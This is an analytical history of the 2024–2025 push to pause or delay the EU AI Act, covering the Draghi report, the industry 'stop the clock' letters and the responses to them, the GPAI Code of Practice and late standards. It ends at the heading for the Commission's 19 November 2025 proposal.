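# The backlash against the EU AI Act, 2024–2025: the Draghi report, the calls to "stop the clock" and the delay that followed

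## 2024: the AI Act's timetable and Draghi's criticism

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations were to take effect in stages over the next three years. Within a year, prominent economists, chief executives and some governments wanted parts of it paused. In July 2026 an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months but left the timetable for general-purpose AI models unchanged. People on both sides of the dispute often spoke of the Act as if it had a single start date, although these two sets of rules had separate timetables.

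A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and firms can build it into many products. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises GPAI providers.

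The Act treats AI systems as high-risk when their use is dangerous to health, safety or rights. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including hiring, education, credit and border control. Annex I lists existing EU laws on products such as lifts and toys, and covers AI that is itself a product under those laws or a safety component of one. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They must show that they have met these requirements before selling a system. National authorities handle most of the enforcement.

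The Act uses words like "appropriate", which are too vague for an engineer to build to. European standards bodies were therefore to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows such a standard is presumed to comply. A voluntary Code of Practice was to serve a similar purpose for GPAI models. Neither the standards nor the code existed when the Act became law, and the timetable was based on the assumption that both would be ready before the duties they explained took effect.

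| Original date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for Annex III systems; Commission enforcement against GPAI providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for Annex I systems |

GPAI providers therefore had to comply with their duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. Confusion about the high-risk dates began early. Privacy Laws & Business' *European Parliament adopts the AI Act* gave 36 months for high-risk systems in general, but that was correct only for those under Annex I.

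The AI Act had wide support when it passed. The European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council, where the national governments sit, approved it unanimously on 21 May. Voters elected a new Parliament in June, so some of the later change in mood came from new members.

### What Draghi wrote

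On 9 September 2024, less than six weeks after the Act entered into force, former European Central Bank president and Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked him for the report a year earlier, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* web page. In it, Draghi calls for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year. The report is nearly 400 pages long and covers subjects from gas prices to defence procurement, with only a few paragraphs on the AI Act.

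Those paragraphs are part of a larger argument about technology. Draghi holds that Europe missed the first internet boom and has suffered for it ever since, as EU productivity growth over the past twenty years roughly matches that of the US once the tech sector is excluded. He sees AI as a second chance, so in his view anything that slows European firms in building or adopting it does serious harm.

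In Part A, the shorter strategy volume, Draghi counts around 100 tech-focused laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He writes that many EU laws are precautionary and prescribe business practices in advance to head off possible risks. His example is the AI Act, and the only provision he singles out is the extra duties for general-purpose AI models above a compute threshold, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". He does not mention the high-risk rules in that passage, which is a little odd in hindsight, since the EU never postponed the provision he named.

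The complaint about the threshold is also a weaker argument about competitiveness than it seems. The duties apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an American developer above the threshold has the same obligations as a French one. Draghi answers, a few lines later, that only larger companies, which are often not European, can afford to comply. That is a fair point about rules that bind small firms, but it fits the compute threshold badly, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10^25 operations is not small in the usual sense. Mistral, the French developer that Draghi names as one of the few European builders of generative AI, is perhaps the awkward case, because it is rich for a start-up but has less money than its rivals.

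Draghi discusses the Act at greater length in Part B of *The future of European competitiveness*, in the chapter on computing and AI. He calls the ambitions of the Act and of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "commendable", but objects to the two laws' complexity and the "risk of overlaps and inconsistencies" between them. As a result, he argues, firms unsure of the law may miss out on early AI innovations, and researchers and developers face heavier burdens in building European models.

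The overlap became one of the report's most repeated points about AI, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) was still citing it more than a year later. Draghi gives no example in the chapter, but bias testing is one. A developer who wants to check a hiring system for bias against an ethnic group needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR mostly forbids firms to process. The AI Act allows such processing for high-risk systems under certain conditions, and the developer has to satisfy both laws.

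He then describes an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards, imposed in advance, for fundamental rights and product safety, and lighter rules that promote investment and innovation. But he adds that the lighter rules should come "without lowering consumer standards", which makes his position unclear. An unavoidable trade-off would mean weakening some safeguard, and he does not say which. If nobody has to lose any protection, the problem he has found is poor drafting, which is smaller and easier to fix.

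His remedies point towards the second reading. He asks the member states to harmonise their AI "sandboxes", schemes in which firms try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. He wants to simplify the rules, particularly for small and medium-sized firms, and to end the overlaps between the GDPR and the Act. He also wants a fast review of the main AI laws at regular intervals, such as every three years. Much of this builds on the Act as it stood. It already required each member state to set up at least one sandbox by August 2026, and provided for yearly reviews of the Annex III list and a full evaluation every four years. In a proposal on cloud services, Draghi even defends the Act as an upper limit, arguing that member states should lose the power to add their own requirements to it.

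Part B twice refers the reader to its governance chapter for detail on removing overlaps, but that chapter never mentions the AI Act. Its three case studies of burdensome law are sustainability reporting, the GDPR and waste legislation. Draghi's general proposals would certainly affect the Act. He recommends a Commission vice-president for simplification, a stress test of all existing EU law at the start of each Commission's term, and a rule that the more specific law prevails when two conflict. But he does not say which articles of the Act he would change, or how.

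The Draghi report does not call for a pause in the AI Act in its chapters on innovation and governance in Part A or on AI and governance in Part B. The closest it comes is recommending that the Commission "postpone initiatives" that look especially harmful to innovation or to small firms. That recommendation is part of a competitiveness test for new proposals, and the AI Act was already law by September 2024. Draghi did call for a pause in the high-risk rules a year later, as Markeviciute (2025) reported for Euronews.

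Draghi was much blunter with the press. "We are killing our companies", he said of Europe's own legislation. ANSA's *AI opens window of opportunities for EU* (2024) applied the remark to both the GDPR and the AI Act, but he may have meant only the GDPR. In a list of quotations on nocash.ro, a similar line about small companies comes straight after an estimate that the GDPR had cut small tech companies' profits by more than 15%. Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024) reports him telling the same press conference that Europe proclaims innovation and then does everything it can "to keep it at a low level".

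A week later, in *Address by Mr. Draghi*, Draghi (2024) told the European Parliament that removing regulatory hurdles for start-ups "is not about deregulation" and that the aim was a balance between caution and innovation. In the same speech he urged Europe to move from "trying to restrain this technology" to understanding how to benefit from it. Both those who wanted a lighter AI Act and those who wanted to keep it could quote the speech without misrepresenting him.

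### How much of the gap comes from regulation

According to Draghi's figures, venture capitalists put an estimated $8 billion into AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the US and $15 billion in China. Draghi also reported that among the top AI start-ups worldwide, American companies took 61% of the funding, Chinese companies 17% and European ones 6%.

Complying with the AI Act cannot have caused any of this, because in 2023 the Act was still a draft under negotiation and its first duties for GPAI providers were two years away. Investors may have anticipated the law, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, but Draghi offers no evidence that they did. The timing is also awkward for a broader version of the claim. By Draghi's own account, EU productivity began to fall behind that of the US in the mid-1990s, two decades before the EU adopted even the GDPR.

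He mostly explains the gap in other ways himself. The American lead in AI, he writes in Part B, is "mostly due to the scale of cloud hyperscalers", meaning the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft, and to the supply of venture capital. When he sets out why innovation in AI, cloud and quantum computing gains less momentum in Europe, he lists three weaknesses:

- Finance: Europe lacks large pension funds and a single capital market, and its prudential rules hold back institutional investors.
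- Skills: the EU turns out 845 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics per million inhabitants each year, against 1,106 in the US, and then loses many of the best to better jobs abroad.
- The single market: jurisdictions are fragmented, and regulations diverge from one member state to the next.

The third item does concern regulation, but the problem is 27 different sets of national rules. The usual remedy is a single EU law that applies directly in every member state, and providing one was part of the AI Act's purpose. This part of Draghi's diagnosis therefore supports having such an Act at least as much as it counts against the one the EU wrote.

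Funds in the EU raise just 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the US. In Part A, Draghi says the causality is "likely more complex" than the usual explanation, which is that European capital markets are small. He thinks start-ups also ask for less money because they have weaker prospects of growing across a fragmented market. Finance, skills and market size all affect one another, so isolating the effect of any single law would take substantial econometric work, which the report does not attempt.

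The Draghi report offers a count of laws, some surveys, and one solid body of evidence, which concerns a law other than the AI Act. It compares around 13,000 EU acts passed between 2019 and 2024 with some 3,500 pieces of federal legislation and 2,000 resolutions in the US. Only 515 of the EU acts came through the ordinary legislative procedure, and thousands of the others are implementing and delegated acts, which fill in technical detail. The US count is too low for a fair comparison because it leaves out the rules that federal agencies issue, which are the nearest American equivalent of those acts. Draghi concedes that different legal systems rule out a direct comparison and that the EU has no common method for measuring regulatory burden. The surveys at least show what firms believe. In a 2023 European Investment Bank survey, 61% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to long-term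 investment.

In 2024 the economic case against the AI Act was a forecast, and the solid evidence Draghi offered concerned the GDPR. He cites 2024 research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that the cost of complying led EU firms to cut the data they store by 26% and the data they process by 15%, relative to comparable American firms. This could plausibly handicap companies that need data to train models. The finding shows that a badly fitted digital law can do measurable harm, which gives some reason to worry about the AI Act, but it does not show how large the Act's effect would be. Nor does the report show how much of the investment gap is due to regulation, let alone to this Act.

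Other economists disagreed about how much regulation mattered. *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists high compliance costs as one of several contributing factors, along with weak use of data and too little private investment in start-ups. Its main criticism is that Draghi focuses too much on hardware and telecoms. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, from ECIPE, a think tank that favours free trade, calls digital regulation "a key factor" in holding back Europe's use of digital technology. But ECIPE puts a lack of investment first among the reasons Europe's tech sector contributes so much less to its economy than America's does.

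### The reception, and the Competitiveness Compass

Business groups welcomed the Draghi report. On the day it was published, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), the lobby group for Europe's digital industry, said that "the answer is not more regulation".

In Washington, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) went further than Draghi, who wanted to exempt small firms from rules that only large companies can manage. ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) argued that any rule too onerous for small businesses should be dropped for large ones too, so that the Act treats every firm the same. ITIF also wanted the AI Office to develop the codes of practice step by step with industry. Applied consistently, its principle could remove much of the Act, whereas Draghi's exemption would keep the Act in place for the companies that build most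 of the powerful models.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) backed the Draghi report's call for large-scale European investment and an ambitious industrial policy, but disagreed with some of its other recommendations. It criticised the Commission more sharply in a separate position paper, warning of "a resurfacing EU deregulation agenda" in von der Leyen's political guidelines for 2024–2029 and in her letters to the incoming commissioners. ETUC called the portrayal of EU law as a burden "reductionist" and argued that many workers still suffer violations of their rights because the authorities do not enforce existing laws. Draghi's case studies do not really answer this objection, since he measures what rules cost firms and grants that their benefits to society are harder to quantify and seldom enter the calculation.

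Parliament's debate on 17 September showed how much opinion had changed since the spring. Members generally welcomed Draghi's proposals, and according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes Mario Draghi’s report*, the majority groups, except for the Socialists and Democrats, favoured reducing the burden on business. That view concerned EU law as a whole, so it is weak evidence of second thoughts about the AI Act in particular.

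Some Commission officials still saw the AI Act as an improvement on earlier rules. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* quotes Werner Stengg, a digital-policy adviser at the Commission, who promised that new regulation would come but "will not be an avalanche". He described the Act's more centralised enforcement as an advance on the GDPR. This is true of GPAI models, which the AI Office supervises from Brussels. For high-risk systems, however, the Act relied largely on national authorities, much as the GDPR does, so the uneven enforcement Draghi had criticised remained possible.

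Before Draghi's report, the Commission had already announced that it would cut companies' reporting obligations by 25%. Draghi urged it to carry this out in full and to go up to 50% for small firms. His report gave the effort an economic rationale and the backing of a well-known figure. The Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic plan for its new term, then made simplification a central policy, with a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The Commission says on the web page for its *High-level conference on competitiveness* that 90% of the Compass's flagship initiatives were "directly inspired by Draghi". The plan did not change the AI Act's dates. The Commission presented it on 29 January 2025, four days before the Act's first bans began to apply.

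## February to August 2025: companies ask for a two-year pause and the Commission refuses

About a week after the AI Act's first bans took effect, political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. More than 60 European companies launched the EU AI Champions Initiative there. The initiative, led by the investment firm General Catalyst, later organised the best-known appeal for a pause. Its launch statement is about capital, talent and bringing AI into established industries such as manufacturing and energy, and does not mention the AI Act. The initiative now claims that over 110 organisations support it.

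There was impatience with regulation around the summit, and the large American developers were the bluntest critics. Google's Kent Walker had called the draft Code of Practice for GPAI models a "step in the wrong direction", according to Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*, and Meta's Joel Kaplan said its requirements were "unworkable and technically unfeasible". On 20 February the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a technology conference in Stockholm that without faster growth Europe would become "some kind of a museum", according to Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a 'museum' if it doesn't innovate in AI* (2025).

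Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs build general-purpose models, but most of the other Champions use AI or build products on other companies' models. A bank that scores borrowers or a firm that sells hiring software could face the Annex III rules, and a maker of medical equipment could face the Annex I rules. A delay would spare such companies some compliance costs, at least for a while.

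They also worried about losing their suppliers. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, told the start-up news site Sifted that his firm was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act", but he feared that OpenAI and other American developers might withdraw their models from an over-regulated Europe (*Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act*, 2025). He also complained that nobody could say how much a company may modify an AI system before taking on the heavier duties of a provider.

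### Governments and lobby groups in June

EU ministers discussed a pause before the Champions took up the idea. At a meeting of telecoms ministers in early June, Poland suggested stopping the clock. Czechia's deputy industry minister wanted a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, as Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Spain's digital minister disagreed, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

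A month before the Commission refused a pause, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president responsible for technology, told the same meeting that the EU should not rule out "postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Helzer and Torres (2025) strongly supported the Polish idea.

Later in June, Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He complained to the Swedish parliament that the Act was to come into force "without there being common standards", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* His complaint was about the high-risk rules, which were still more than a year away, not the GPAI duties due in August.

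CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, focused first on the GPAI duties. On 26 June, as the EU's heads of government met in Brussels, it asked them for a "bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention". CCIA's *AI Act* (2025) sets no fixed length for the pause, which was to last as long as the necessary standards were unavailable or delayed.

### The two letters

Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health-technology company Kry, took his cue from Kristersson and drafted a letter within days. Sifted published it on 30 June, with signatories from the AI video company Synthesia, the coding start-up Lovable and several venture capital firms. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) presents the letter's most quoted phrase, "rushed ticking time bomb", as a description of the law. In the passage quoted in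 Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), the phrase refers to a hurried implementation plan, which the founders contrast with the workable one they want.

Schildt and his co-signatories argued that Europe would end up with a fragmented market because the code was unfinished. Synthesia's policy head, Alexandru Voica, told Sifted that each member state would have to interpret and enforce the rules in its own way. That was a real danger for high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly supervise, but a poor argument about the code, because the AI Office alone supervises GPAI providers. The founders had a better point about size. Julia Elf, who runs a company with Schildt, told Sifted that big firms could afford the lawyers and would probably be fine, while start-ups might move elsewhere.

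The Champions published their own letter, headed "Stop the Clock", on 3 July. It opens by praising Europe's balance between regulation and innovation, and cites Draghi on competitiveness. The signatories complain of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and ask the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations take effect. They name both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the GPAI duties due in August 2025, for which the code had "yet to be released".

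The Champions wanted the two years to give companies time to prepare and the EU time for "further simplification of the new rules", covering GPAI models as well as high-risk systems. A clock-stop in the strict sense only delays the duties, but the Champions hoped that some would also be lighter after the pause. They said they had detailed proposals ready, but the letter includes neither these nor an estimate of what the existing rules would cost.

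Press reports differed on how many people had signed. SiliconANGLE, following the *Financial Times*, gave 44 chief executives, Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* gave 46 and Quinn gave 49. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* printed 50 names, of which 46 were companies and four were associations or the initiative itself. The list on the campaign's site has since grown to 58.

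Alphabet and Meta are not on either list, and the letter's signatories present themselves as leaders of European companies. Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* nevertheless counted the two among the companies calling for the pause, and Techzine made a similar mistake. The error may come from a report, repeated in OODA Loop's *EU sticks with timeline for AI rules*, that Alphabet, Meta and other American companies "as well as European businesses" had urged a delay. That claim was accurate, but the American companies had done so through CCIA Europe's lobbying, not by signing this letter.

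Siemens and SAP also did not sign the letter, though Siemens Energy, a separate company, did. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that he had refused because the letter did not go far enough. According to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*, he wanted substantive changes to the law during any pause. The Champions had asked for something similar in milder terms, so the disagreement was smaller than it sounded. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, also called for a revised law, but neither Techzine nor osna.fm reports him saying that a delay would be insufficient.

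### Was there a case for a pause?

The Champions' complaint about the GPAI code was accurate when they made it. *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission missed it by more than two months, publishing the code on 10 July, a week after the letter and about three weeks before the GPAI duties applied.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) acknowledges that three weeks is very little time to absorb a new compliance document. Signatories might need longer for some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, and the AI Office promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they did not implement everything at once.

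The consequences of complying late were also mild. The Commission could not enforce the rules against new models until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A two-year pause for new models would have ended on the same day that older models had to comply. Developers launching a new model in autumn 2025 were under some pressure because they had to comply from the day of launch, but the Act had set out the underlying duties since 2024.

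A pause might have hurt many of the companies that asked for it. Most of the Champions are potential customers for general-purpose AI models, and without the information that the Act requires providers to give them, they would have had to do more of the checking themselves.

A pause also faced a practical obstacle, because the dates were in the Act and changing them required the consent of Parliament and the Council. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that even a change of dates would have to go back through the legislative process. The Champions published their letter 30 days before the GPAI duties applied, which was probably too little time to amend the law.

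The case for delaying the high-risk rules was much stronger. Those duties are more detailed, the standards meant to explain them were late, and legislators still had 13 months to pass an amendment. But the Champions did not justify the length of the pause. Virkkunen had spoken of postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready, while the Champions wanted two years regardless of the standards. A delay alone would also not have answered Weber's question about modified systems, because companies needed clear guidance from the Commission on that.

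### The replies

The main reply came on 9 July, when 43 organisations and nine individual experts wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners. Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and the digital-rights network EDRi were among them. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) objects that nobody had produced "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work, and asks for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

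They also feared that a small amendment would grow into a larger one. They cited the Commission's first simplification package, on corporate sustainability, which they thought had gone far beyond its stated aims and "significantly diluted" the laws it changed. The Champions' letter gives this fear some support, since its signatories openly wanted to use the pause to change the rules.

The 9 July letter also blames industry for the missing standards. It says companies were "mainly responsible for delaying this process" and were now using the delay as a reason to stop the clock. The letter cites a source for its separate claim that industry had too much influence over the standards, but none for this charge. Even if the charge is true, a start-up with no seat on a standards committee would still have had no standards to follow.

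Academics concentrated on the GPAI rules. On 25 June the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 40 others urged von der Leyen not to let companies weaken the code. They warned that the main developers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. They also argued that weaker rules for model developers would shift compliance work on to start-ups and small firms. Schildt's letter five days later called for a pause, also on behalf of start-ups. Both could be right, because lighter GPAI duties help start-ups that train their own models and hurt those that build on somebody else's.

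Other critics thought industry had already won enough. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Tech Policy Press's *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* argues that the code was finished by the time the Champions wrote, since participants saw an overview of the final text on 3 July. It adds that earlier changes had already weakened the code.

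Members of the European Parliament were less united. In March, eight of the Act's negotiators, from four political groups and the Spanish government, protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025) that the draft code made it voluntary for developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The letter did not discuss a pause. In June, the Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari favoured stopping the clock for certain parts of the Act if standards were late. IAPP reports that the Irish MEP Michael McNamara found a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

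Zenner had some sympathy with the complaint. He said Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still wanted regulators to implement the Act as best they could, because he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at "a little bit of opposition".

### The refusal and the signing of the code

The Commission answered the Champions within a day. On 4 July its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He pointed to the deadlines in the legal text for GPAI models and high-risk systems (Foo, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025).

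Regnier had ruled out ignoring the dates in the Act, which the Commission had no power to do anyway, but he had not ruled out proposing new ones. That same week, Virkkunen had said she would decide on a possible pause by late August, according to IAPP, and the Commission was already planning a wider simplification of its digital laws. Kristersson evidently saw an opening, and later in July he asked von der Leyen to include a grace period for the AI Act in the simplification package, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) reported in September.

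After the Commission published the code, developers could choose whether to sign it. The AI Office would focus on whether signatories kept to the code, while other companies would have to explain their own methods and could expect more requests for information. Meta refused to sign on 18 July. Kaplan wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a post reproduced in The Fly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. He cited the Champions' letter in support, but wrongly named Bosch, Siemens and SAP among its signatories. The Act's negotiators had made the opposite complaint in March, that the draft covered too little of what the law required.

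Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) that Google signed, though Walker said it was still concerned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were also on the first list of 26 companies, which the Commission released on 1 August. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Bertuzzi reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

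Mistral also signed the code, four weeks after its chief executive signed the request for a two-year pause. The request could still have been sincere, since a company can dislike a deadline and prepare for it anyway, but Mistral's signature suggests that the leading European developer found the finished code tolerable. Black Forest Labs was not on the first list of signatories, but it was on the European Commission's list by September 2026, while Meta was still absent.

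The GPAI duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the date set in the Act. They also applied to Meta, because refusing to sign the code did not exempt a company from the law.

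## September to November 2025: the Commission proposes a delay for high-risk systems

On 16 September 2025, about six weeks after the GPAI duties took effect, Draghi returned to Brussels to speak at a conference on what the EU had done with his report. His speech was mostly about investment, energy prices and industrial policy. On regulation, he started with the GDPR, which he said had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones, and then called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*).

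Draghi said the rules already in force had "landed without major complications", and that the code of practice and the Commission's August guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. In 2024 he had criticised the compute threshold for general-purpose AI models, but he now objected to the high-risk rules instead and wanted the EU to pause them "until we better understand the drawbacks".

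Draghi did not ask to pause the GPAI duties or say how long the pause on the high-risk rules should last, whereas the Champions had wanted a two-year pause for both. His remarks also slightly weaken the Champions' case for delaying the GPAI duties, though those duties had applied for only six weeks, without enforcement.

It is hard to see how Draghi's pause would end, because people usually discover a rule's drawbacks by applying it, and nobody would have to apply the rules during a pause. The Commission could at least ask companies that had started complying early what it was costing them, and it happened to open a survey of that kind on the day he spoke.

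Draghi also wanted enforcement to rest on "ex post assessment", which would judge models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks. This goes well beyond a pause, because the high-risk rules require providers to show that a system complies before they sell it. The rules require this because someone refused a job or a loan by a faulty system may never find out why. If regulators acted only on demonstrated risks, they would have to wait for such cases to come to light. Draghi did not say which pre-sale checks he would drop.

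### Late standards and missing authorities

The strongest argument for a delay was practical and concerned the Act's harmonised standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had given the job of writing them to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose members come from more than 20 countries and include companies, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the final Act, and had to revise its request in June 2025 to match it.

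The committee's slides in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) list April 2025 as the original deadline for the standards and August 2026 as the new one, the month the Annex III duties were to begin. The committee expected to deliver its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, well over a year late. Even on that schedule, companies would have had little or no time to use the standards before the duties applied.

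The committee blamed the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also blames disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Neither account supports the NGOs' claim in July that industry was mainly to blame, although a committee secretariat would probably not accuse its own members in front of the Council.

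In October the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a shortcut that let a standard skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, so it was already clear, a month before the Commission proposed a delay, that they would miss the August date.

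They had known since at least April 2025, when Markeviciute reported that CEN-CENELEC did not expect to finish before 2026. At the time, the Commission spoke of "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies. Virkkunen first raised the idea of postponing parts of the Act in June.

Many national governments also missed their deadline of 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the high-risk rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Six weeks later, Kroet and Genovese reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that it was still unclear in most member states who the regulator would be.

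Even a company that was ready could be held up, because some high-risk systems need a check by an independent body before they go on sale, and a member state cannot approve such bodies until it has an authority to do so. Hanane Taidi, who heads the testing industry's association, TIC Council, said that until then "the system cannot fully function" (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). The delay that some governments wanted would partly relieve a problem that governments had caused.

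In one Commission consultation, 62 companies that develop AI named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as their main obstacle. But in a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% reported uncertainty about the law's scope and which rules applied to them, while only 18% reported trouble getting standards, guidance or other tools. A later start date would reduce the uncertainty about scope only if someone used the extra time to clarify it.

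### Berlin, Washington and the technology companies

France and Germany publicly backed the delay at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November, the day before the Commission published its proposal. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Macron and Virkkunen attended, along with ministers from 23 member states, according to the German Federal Chancellor's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. Germany had already called for a delay, and CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* reports that the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, now supported a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules.

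Le Hénanff said the Act came with "too many uncertainties" and that Europe could not risk holding back its companies while the United States and China led in AI. Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, preferred to build products first and then examine how they work, according to *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025). His position was close to Draghi's on ex post enforcement, and both wanted a different kind of law as well as a delay.

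Merz and Macron both welcomed a one-year postponement. The heise online article *Sovereignty Summit* said it applied to high-risk rules for large language models, which confuses the Act's rules for high-risk systems with its rules for general-purpose AI models.

A draft that moved the Annex III duties to December 2027 had leaked before the summit, so the Commission's dates cannot have come from the summit. Governments could have influenced the draft earlier. The Commission discussed the package with them in Council working parties in June and September, and on 23 October the EU's heads of government asked the Commission for "further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital law.

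The evidence of American influence is thinner, although some of the pressure was public. President Donald Trump had threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies, and the Commission answered that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the EU's "sovereign right". CCIA Europe had lobbied for a pause since June.

The claim that this pressure moved the Commission comes mainly from a *Financial Times* article of 7 November. The article, carried by The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), said the Commission was proposing to pause parts of the Act "amid intense pressure" from big technology companies and the US government. Nolan (2025), in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act*, notes that the *Financial Times* had seen a draft of the proposal and interviewed an official. The unnamed official said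 the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act, according to Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025). Reuters could not immediately verify the *Financial Times* report.

The Commission confirmed only that "a reflection" on possible delays was "still ongoing", according to Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025). The draft is good evidence that the Commission was planning a delay, but the only evidence about its motive is one anonymous remark, and engaging with a trading partner does not necessarily mean giving in to it.

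Other accusations are even vaguer. Members of the European Parliament, also unnamed, suggested to Armangau and Genovese that Big Tech had stalled on compliance and was spending more than ever on lobbying. Tech Policy Press' *At the Sovereignty Summit, Europe Put Startups on Stage* notes that Bitkom, the German digital association that held the summit's largest side event, has large technology companies among its members. But the article reports only a rumour about what those companies wanted, and it concerns Europe's move away from their services, not the AI Act.

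There is also evidence that American companies did not get their way. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) lists European technology groups among those pressing for a pause and reports opposition in sectors from banking to energy. The big American developers had the most to gain from lighter GPAI duties, but the Commission did not postpone those duties. On the day the proposal was published, CCIA complained that the Commission had failed to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk.

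The late standards would explain a delay even without pressure from Washington. Political pressure may well have affected its length and what else the Commission attached to it, but nobody has produced a document that shows this.

### The proposal of 19 November

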